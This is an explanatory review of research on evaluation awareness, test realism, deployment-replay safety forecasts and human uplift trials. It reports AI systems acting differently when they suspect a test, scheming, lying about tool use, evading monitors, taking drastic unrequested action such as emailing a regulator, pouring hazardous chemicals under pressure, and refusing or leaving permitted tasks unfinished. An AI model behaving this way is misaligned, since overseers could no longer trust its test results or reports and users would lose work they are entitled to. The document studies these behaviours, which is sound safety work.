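*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, mentioning the test in its output, and behaving differently because of it. A high AUROC shows only that the model can recognise tests. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to change whether the model classifies its situation as a test and see whether its behaviour changes.

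The simplest way to check whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested is to tell it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" at the start reduced this to 7 percent. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it.

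Since only the line changed, it almost certainly caused the drop. But peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and tried only this one change to the prompt, picked as the most "telling" from an earlier post. The line also both announces a test and, by mentioning behaviour, gives a hint of its purpose.

*HarvestBench* (2026) separates these effects. In this game, a model can avoid running over animals if it accepts some loss. Sonnet 5 normally killed 19 percent of the animals, but 10 percent when told that this was an evaluation. Haiku 4.5 showed no significant change. When also told that their treatment of animals would be scored, both models killed fewer than 1 percent.

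Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found something similar at OpenAI when they studied how models react to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation moved its results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong. All six models also did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real work, and the gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. Awareness can therefore make a model look more dangerous as well as safer. For example, a model that thinks a test is about persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

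Researchers can also intervene without adding a message. When Schoen and colleagues (2025) edited models' written reasoning, removing thoughts about being tested increased covert misbehaviour, and inserting them reduced it. Similar edits have had little effect on some open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), perhaps because their answers were already fixed. When Anthropic researchers suppressed internal features of Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

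### What a safety claim loses

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, express the problem as a subtraction:

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is how often a behaviour occurs in test-like conditions and P_D is how often it occurs in conditions like real use. In their example, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests, comfortably below a limit of 10 percent. If being in a test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, ED is −0.20 and the rate in use is 25 percent.

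Testers have to compare a model's behavior in tests and in real use directly to find out whether it differs. Running more tests of the same kind can't reveal a difference, and neither can averaging over both conditions, because a model that schemes half the time in both can have the same average as one that schemes in every real case and never in tests. For some scenarios, there may be no real cases to compare with.

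A model's ability to recognise tests weakens some claims more than others. If a model sabotages a project in a test, that still shows it can do so under those conditions, whether or not it believed the scenario was real. A claim about how often it does so is weaker. A claim that the behaviour is rare enough to ignore may be false, especially for deception, which a model has most reason to hide from testers. According to the AI news site Transformer, the evaluation group Apollo Research wrote that, given how often GPT-6 Astra recognised tests, "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment.

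### Measuring realism

The obvious remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use, which requires a way to measure progress. The easiest measure is stated awareness, which is how often the model mentions that it may be in a test. This probably underestimates how often the model recognises a test, because it can do so without mentioning it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared stated awareness of being tested with internal signals of it in six open-weight models. In every model, a simple classifier using internal activity could distinguish test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9 percent of replies contained no sign of awareness. Prompts with stronger internal signals were hardly more likely to produce a comment about a test (all correlations were below 0.19).

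When the team artificially strengthened the classifier's signal in four of the models, those models' stated awareness of being tested rose. The signal therefore seems related to a belief about being tested, and not just to the style of benchmark questions.

Testers can also ask the model directly whether a transcript came from a test. Li and colleagues asked each model up to five questions and took the share of answers that indicated a test. They treat this share as an upper limit on how often the model recognizes tests unprompted, since a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that the model answers honestly.

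The result also depends on details that seem unimportant. Questions that worked well for one model could reduce another's AUROC by up to 0.08. Which model wrote the real transcripts accounted for 11 percent of the variation in scores, and every model that judged the transcripts rated Claude's as more like real use.

The realism win rate is a related measure. Testers show the model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one real, and ask which is more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks the test transcript. If the model couldn't tell them apart, the rate would be 50 percent. A rate of 10 percent means the model correctly identifies the test in nine pairs out of ten, roughly equivalent to an AUROC of 0.90.

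### The environment and the task

Souly and colleagues divide the causes of awareness into two kinds. The first is a flaw in the environment, such as a tool that returns suspiciously convenient results. The second is the task itself, which may arouse suspicion even in a well-simulated environment because few real users ask an AI system to do it.

To separate the causes, the team collected real sessions in which the institute's staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model summarised the tasks, and the team ran them in a simulated environment it had built by studying Claude Code's tools and the messages Claude Code exchanges with its underlying model. Since the tasks matched, any remaining difference had to come mainly from the environment.

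The models tested could barely distinguish these simulated sessions from real ones. The best, Opus 4.5 Preview, was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But all of them identified the sabotage scenarios much more easily, often citing the unusually high stakes in their reasoning. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that evaluation awareness in open-weight models depended more on the plausibility of the task than on the realism of the scenario.

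The near-chance result may slightly overstate how realistic the simulated sessions were. All the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated sessions it had produced itself. Work by Li and colleagues suggests that such differences in authorship can affect the models' judgments.

The models mentioned that they might be in a test less often than their ability to recognise the sabotage tests would suggest. Opus 4.5 Preview did so in 12.7 percent of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1 percent with it, compared with 26.5 and 36.3 percent for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned a possible test, but this is weak evidence about its awareness because the team could not see its reasoning.

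Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be valid when the task itself makes the model suspect it is being tested. If the same task occurs in real use, it should arouse the same suspicion, and the model should behave as it did in the test. This argument seems right but incomplete, because a model doing a real job for weeks could collect evidence that the job is real, which a short test can't reproduce.

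The team also has some anecdotal evidence that behaviour in the tests carried over to real use. While preparing the study, a team member asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format descriptions of the scenarios, and it refused because the research involved deception. The request was genuine, and the refusal resembled those in the tests.

### Spending more to make tests realistic

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (September 2026), Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues tried two ways of making Petri's tests more convincing.

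Their first method, critique refinement, uses more computation for everything the auditor writes. The auditor drafts four versions of its next message or tool result. In each of two rounds, a copy of the model under test criticises anything in the drafts that looks like a test, and the auditor revises them. The copy then compares the versions in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the winner goes into the conversation. The team applied this method to 149 scenarios.

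Their other method, DISH, runs the model inside real deployment software, such as Claude Code, with the real system prompt and tool definitions. The auditor still simulates the tool outputs. The team tested DISH on 12 coding scenarios and a reworded version of each. The table gives the realism win rates.

| Model under test | Standard test | With critique refinement | Standard coding test | Coding test with DISH |
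|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped, and using them together gave the highest win rate for every model in the coding tests. For DISH, only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. All the win rates were far below 50 percent. Even after critique refinement, Opus 4.8 picked out the test in 93 percent of pairs.

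The sensitive tasks explain only part of this. When Ahlqvist and colleagues recreated 50 real Claude Code sessions, using the same opening request, neither method alone brought the win rate to 20 percent for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The older models in the UK study found a similar comparison almost impossible. Newer models may well be better at noticing flaws in a simulated environment, although the two studies used different questions and transcripts.

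Stated awareness can mislead because a model may rarely mention tests but still be able to recognize them. In an earlier variant of critique refinement with 11 rounds of revision, Opus 4.7's score for stated awareness fell from 0.19 to below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its realism win rate rose only from 3 to 11 percent, which means that when asked, the model could still identify the test in 89 percent of pairs.

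Greater realism also reduced coverage. The revisions tended to pull conversations away from the scenario the testers intended, especially with GPT-5.5, whose score for keeping to that scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73. GPT-5.5's criticisms mentioned the scenario's purpose about one-fifth as often as those of Opus 4.8.

In the standard tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it had documents proving wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and could not reach a human. The more realistic tests never combined these conditions, so GPT-5.5 appeared to behave better in them. Sonnet 4.6 appeared to behave worse in these tests because it more often went along with harmful requests when they came up gradually within routine work. An assessor probably needs both kinds of test.

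For a similar cost, the team could instead let the auditor take 235 turns rather than 30 and explore several versions of each conversation, which produced more worrying behaviour. But even the most realistic of these conversations had a win rate of 18 percent for Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28 percent for critique refinement on the same 50 scenarios. The choice depends on whether the tester mainly wants to find failures or to be confident in a test that finds none.

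Critique refinement also lets a copy of the tested model influence the test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign that any copy tried to help the tested model pass, but they didn't test for this specifically. Replaying real conversations avoids some of the difficulty of simulation and produces rates of test awareness close to those in ordinary use.

### From chat to a robot arm

Most scenario tests use text, even for models that may control machines. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) checked whether results in chat predict what the same models do with a robot.

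Each of the 11 tasks combines an innocent request with a hazard in the scene. For example, someone asks for a buffer solution, but the two stock bottles contain bleach and hydrochloric acid, which produce chlorine gas when mixed. In the chat version, the model explains what an imagined robot should do. Other versions tell the model that it is the robot, replace the description with an image, or ask for a complete plan. In the two closed-loop versions, one in text and one with a simulated arm, the model issues one command at a time and sees the result before choosing the next. The information that reveals the hazard is available in every version.

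Alt ran 11,480 episodes with six models, including harmless versions of each task. In the hazardous versions, the share of episodes with an unsafe action rose from 14 percent in chat to 47 percent with the simulated arm. Three open-weight models caused the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2 to 80 percent, Kimi K3 from 12 to 80, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42 to 90. Two GPT models stayed at or below 10 percent in every version, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11 to 31 percent. In a chat test alone, DeepSeek would therefore have looked about as safe as the GPT models.

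In 73 percent of unsafe episodes, the models identified the hazard before acting. DeepSeek, for example, noted that mixing the two liquids would release chlorine, planned to mention this in its final report, and then mixed them. Many failures came after the model had refused and the operator had insisted. With the closed loop, Fable 5.2 acted unsafely on the original instruction in only two of 220 episodes, but complied under pressure in another 54. The GPT models never complied under pressure, but they left at least a fifth of the harmless closed-loop tasks unfinished.

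These results cover only 11 tasks, all in a simulator, and may not carry over to the real world. Evaluation awareness was also a problem for Alt. In early versions, models often suspected a test when they met a hazard immediately, so the final version starts with one or two ordinary jobs. Where the reasoning was visible, models still appeared to suspect a test in 19 percent of single-turn episodes and 6 percent of closed-loop ones. Most of these episodes came from DeepSeek, which acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it seemed suspicious, compared with 39 percent of its other episodes.

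It is tempting to conclude that suspicion made DeepSeek more careful. But suspicion was more common in the single-turn versions, where unsafe actions were rarer anyway, and the two percentages appear to combine all the versions. This could produce the whole difference, as an example with invented numbers shows:

| | Unsafe when suspicious | Unsafe otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 24 of 120 (20%) | 56 of 280 (20%) |
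| Closed loop | 7 of 10 (70%) | 133 of 190 (70%) |
| All episodes | 31 of 130 (24%) | 189 of 470 (40%) |

Here suspicion has no effect within either version, but the totals look almost exactly like DeepSeek's.

Comparing episodes within each version would remove this problem but leave others. Some hazards may be obvious enough to make a model both suspect a test and refuse. Suspicion can also lead to the unsafe action. In one bleach episode, DeepSeek reasoned that it was in a simulated test where refusing might be correct, then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured. To measure the effect of suspicion, a tester would have to induce it, for example by announcing a test in a random half of the episodes in each version.

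## Predicting a model's behaviour by replaying real conversations

OpenAI estimates how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use by giving it real conversations that users had with an earlier model. Using real conversations is meant to reduce the risk that the model recognises a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls this method deployment simulation and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

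### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. Its researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.

An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers add any important ones to their list, write grading instructions for each kind, and then leave those instructions unchanged. A grading model applies them to every new reply. If it flags 20 replies in 100,000 as harassment, the researchers forecast that GPT-5.4 will produce harassment at the same rate after release.

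Once the model is public, the same grader labels a sample of its real replies. The researchers check whether they missed any kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate rose or fell as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were to the real ones. Because the forecast is fixed before release, this check can show that it was wrong. The robot models of Webster and colleagues could not be tested this way because they were fitted to the team's own trials.

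The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Random sampling therefore represents each kind of conversation in proportion to how often it occurs, but only among the conversations that were eligible for the study.

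The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate, or harmful relationships with users, such as encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

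### Direction and size

OpenAI's usual tests for harmful content include hard prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with deployment simulation on 13 cases in which the real rate of a type of harmful content changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases (92 percent), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54 percent). Across all tracked categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84 percent of changes of at least 1.5-fold.

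Extremism accounts for three of the six errors made with hard prompts. The models' unsafe rate on the extremism prompts was zero every time, so the prompts did not predict a direction of change, and the team counted each tie as an error. Without extremism, the scores are nine out of ten for simulation and seven out of ten for hard prompts. With smaller changes included, they are 20 and 16 out of 27. Simulation seems better, but there are too few cases to say by how much.

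Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of 1.5-fold. For a behaviour that really occurs in 10 replies out of 100,000, that would mean a forecast of about 15 or 7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much closer than this and others much further off:

| Behaviour (rates per 100,000 replies) | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
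|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low because it predicted a large fall in this behaviour, which instead became three times as common. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

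They also tested whether the forecasts were better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. The forecasts were no better overall. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold and in only three of the other nine, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much.

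The average score depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The team originally recorded GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and correcting this one number turned a small advantage for simulation into a small disadvantage. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the comparison does not show which method is better on average.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. This is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it sounds, because some behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others and mostly stay that way between releases. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation with GPT-5.4's real rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for the old GPT-5.2 rates.

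### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real ChatGPT, or because people use the new model differently. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was public and had it replay its own conversations. This replay involved the same model and users as the real conversations, so any systematic difference from the real rate had to come from the replay environment. They also compared this replay with GPT-5.4's replay of the older GPT-5.2 conversations. Both replays used the same model and environment, so the difference between them had to come from the conversations.

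The two errors multiply:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate replaying new conversations) × (rate replaying new conversations / forecast)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a behaviour really occurs 30 times in 100,000 replies. It occurs 10 times in 100,000 when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations and 12 times when it replays the older ones, and the forecast is the second figure. The environment lowers the rate by a factor of three, but using the older conversations raises it by a fifth, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 2.5.

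The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the main problem was that replies were generated with different software from ChatGPT's, and OpenAI has since fixed this. This is encouraging because engineers can repair software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. Forecasts for later releases will show how much the fix helped.

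OpenAI might also be able to correct for the environment's effect on the forecast before a release. It could have GPT-5.2 replay its own conversations, compare the resulting rates with GPT-5.2's real ones, and adjust the forecast for GPT-5.4 by the same factor. SureSim corrects a robot simulator in a similar way. The correction would help only if the environment distorted both models' behaviour by about the same factor.

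The choice of conversations matters too. In a typical category, a single model's rate varied more from week to week than rates differed between successive models, though OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during this time. Williams and colleagues now think it may be better to sample only the most recent conversations. Even those may predict behaviour poorly if a new model comes with new tools and people start using it for different work.

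### Only one reply

Each replay ends after a single new reply. tianpan.co's *Shadow Replay Punishes the Model That Would Have Changed the Conversation* (2026) explains that in a longer replay, if the new model gives a different first answer, the user's recorded second message still responds to the old model's answer. A better model can then score worse because its answers don't fit the rest of the recording.

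Stopping after one reply avoids this, but the new model is then always continuing an older model's conversation. This could make it hard to detect failures that develop over many of a model's own replies, such as encouraging a lonely user to depend on it. The forecast for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three, although that error may have other causes. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement.

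Longer simulations also need a language model to play the user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users revealed different failures than real people did. The simulated users also represented speakers of African American and Indian English least well.

### Whether a replay looks real

The team compared evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 across real conversations, replays and a set of traditional tests. The traditional tests ranged from coding and mathematics problems to scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming.

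When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of each group of traditional tests as tests. It gave the same label to 5.38 percent of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1 percent of replays. The false alarms mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The other two measures come from the model's written reasoning. In alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour, GPT-5.2 stated that someone was testing its alignment in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations. It reasoned about how people might grade or oversee it in 62 to 76 percent of alignment tests and 0.12 percent of real conversations. On all three measures, the rates for replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations.

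Replays are unlikely to look very artificial, since everything except the last reply is a real conversation. The traditional tests were also easy to recognise as tests, because they included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". Still, replays are much more realistic than invented scenarios, even carefully disguised ones.

Anthropic's alignment researchers have criticised asking a model afterwards whether a transcript is realistic, including in earlier work by Williams and colleagues. They consider the answers hard to interpret because nobody knows how well calibrated models are on such questions. The true rate of suspicion may therefore not be 5 percent. The comparison between 5.38 and 5.1 percent is more reliable, because any general bias in the detector should affect both figures.

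### Simulating the tools

Replay is much harder when the model is an agent that edits files and sends requests over a network. A session may involve hundreds of tool calls, and the results depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by replaying agent sessions without letting the models call tools, but such a test can't show what an agent would do next with a tool's results.

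Williams and colleagues had a second language model make up the tool results. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI's own staff, with GPT-5.5 replaying work originally done by GPT-5.4. The simulator had four aids:

- It could read the original session, so that an identical command could return an identical result, including an error.
- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and could run commands on it in an isolated container.
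- It could search a database of tool calls and results from other sessions.
- It could read from network services but not change anything on them.

To measure realism, the team showed GPT-5.4 the start of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all four, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

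The result is impressive, but it applies only to one judge and to sessions for which OpenAI had a complete copy of the code. The simulator used GPT-5.4, and a newer model might notice flaws that GPT-5.4 misses. The original session helps less when the new model takes a very different approach, which may be when an accurate forecast matters most.

Realistic tool results won't necessarily stop a model from suspecting a test, because real tools can arouse suspicion too. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reply explains that models often mention tests in both real and simulated sessions when a tool fails or a file has changed unexpectedly.

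OpenAI has used the method before several releases. Its safety report on GPT-5.5 estimated that the model was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in internal coding work. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this behaviour was minor. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, the monitor rated 0.01 percent of each model's sessions at level 3 and none at level 4.

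OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But it also reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning, and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to try. Monitors and graders often rely on a model's reasoning to recognise deception. Some of the reduction could therefore be because Astra's misbehaviour is harder to detect, although Astra also did better than Sol in OpenAI's other alignment tests.

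### Replay with public conversations

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have repeated these forecasts. Another group would need a developer's private conversations, both to replay and to check the results. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

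Three GPT-5-series models each replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations. The estimated rates were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category were right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That may be enough for a rough warning but not for a close comparison between models.

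Outside auditors usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When the team hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviours rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) examined the public version more closely in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. Replaying WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the conversations came from much older models. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to tool use than for the others. This is unsurprising because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3 percent are just a greeting.

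They also compared 15 models from four companies by having GPT-5.4 judge their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of them also had published scores from Petri, which tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. Both methods rated the same model as better aligned in 53 of the 55 pairs.

It is odd that the rankings from ordinary chats and extreme scenarios agree so closely, and Sheahan and Carroll don't know why. They suggest that ordinary replies may reveal something that also predicts dangerous behaviour. Alternatively, common faults such as overconfidence and excessive compliance may largely determine the Petri scores too, in which case we can't learn much about rare, serious failures from either ranking.

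Another concern is that the judge, an OpenAI model, may favour OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also from OpenAI, so this doesn't rule out a shared bias.

### Failures too rare to appear

If a failure occurs in one conversation out of ten million, the chance that it appears at least once in a random sample of a million is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

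A clean simulation of a million conversations would therefore miss the failure about nine times out of ten. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the team would need about 30 million conversations. If people held 100 million conversations a day with the released model, the failure would happen about ten times a day.

OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and recommends adversarial tests for rarer ones. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations, then correcting for the oversampling, as car testers do with dangerous drivers.

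A new kind of failure has to be more common than a known one to be detected, because auditors don't know what to look for. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would detect any that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour would have to affect about one reply in 35,000 to almost certainly occur that often.

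The main evidence that auditing a model by replaying real conversations works is that such an audit would have detected calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release. This was an easy case because, according to OpenAI, calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study.

OpenAI gave the coding monitor a harder test by removing each known type of misbehaviour from its instructions in turn, to see how it would rate something unfamiliar. Of the sessions that had originally received a 3, the monitor still rated 95 percent at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. At the time, people mainly reviewed sessions rated 3 or 4, so they could have missed most of the serious failures of a new kind. OpenAI said it was developing extra checks for unusual cases with lower ratings.

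Replay can also concentrate on failures instead of sampling ordinary use. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched more than 250,000 real agent sessions for moments when the agent had done something undesirable. It cut each of those sessions off just before the mistake and had nine frontier models take the next turn. On average, the models responded acceptably only 26.7 percent of the time. They did much better when they only had to write a valid tool command (67.9 percent) than when they needed to check something before going ahead (8.1 percent), such as reading the error log before restarting a failed job.

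Like a search for failures in a driving simulator, this method finds weaknesses quickly but doesn't estimate how often they occur in ordinary use. It also starts from mistakes that older agents already made, so it may miss situations where only the new model would fail.

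## Trials with people and observation after release

Researchers use uplift trials to measure how much a language model helps people do a task. Replaying conversations can't predict this, although it can help predict what the model will write. In a trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to attempt the task with or without the model, then compare the results. If 20 percent succeed with the model and 10 percent without it, the model has doubled the success rate. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may already be more skilled or determined than people who don't.

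Many of these trials concern biology, because developers and governments worry that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. One group of 76 had only the internet, while the other 77 participants could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

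The tasks represented the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

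| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.60) |
| Growing cells, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.60) |

Hong and colleagues report the first interval, and the other two are approximate, calculated from the counts. The main result shows no sign of uplift, but it is very imprecise. It is consistent with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

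The trial was imprecise because very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After seeing the low completion rates, the team pooled the results of all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that models would multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the planned one because the team chose it after seeing those rates. But the group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, and succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner, so a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

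Experts and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 12 and 27 percent, so they overestimated both the novices and the models. Their estimates of biological risk converged after they learned the results and saw one another's forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They also predicted that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

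### What written tests had suggested

Written tests had suggested a much larger effect. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had 57 novices work on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though this comparison is less clear because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use models.

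The intervals for the two studies do not quite overlap, but one ratio measures accurate answers and the other measures finished laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

One explanation is that laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Novices may also be bad at using models. Two-fifths of those with access never uploaded an image, and in the computer study, models alone often did better than novices using them.

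Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. Before assembling DNA by hand, participants had to choose the right fragments, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right ones, but many of them had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right fragments with the right method, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the manual part may therefore have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) rather than 21 percent (12 of 56).

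If everyone who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, it makes the trial less reassuring about newer models, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Another trial would be needed to measure how much that helps a novice in the laboratory.

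### Developers working on their own projects

In software, researchers can run a trial on people's real work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced developers. They supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects on which they had worked for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor called Cursor. The effect of AI is

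S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a value of −50 percent would mean that AI halved the time.

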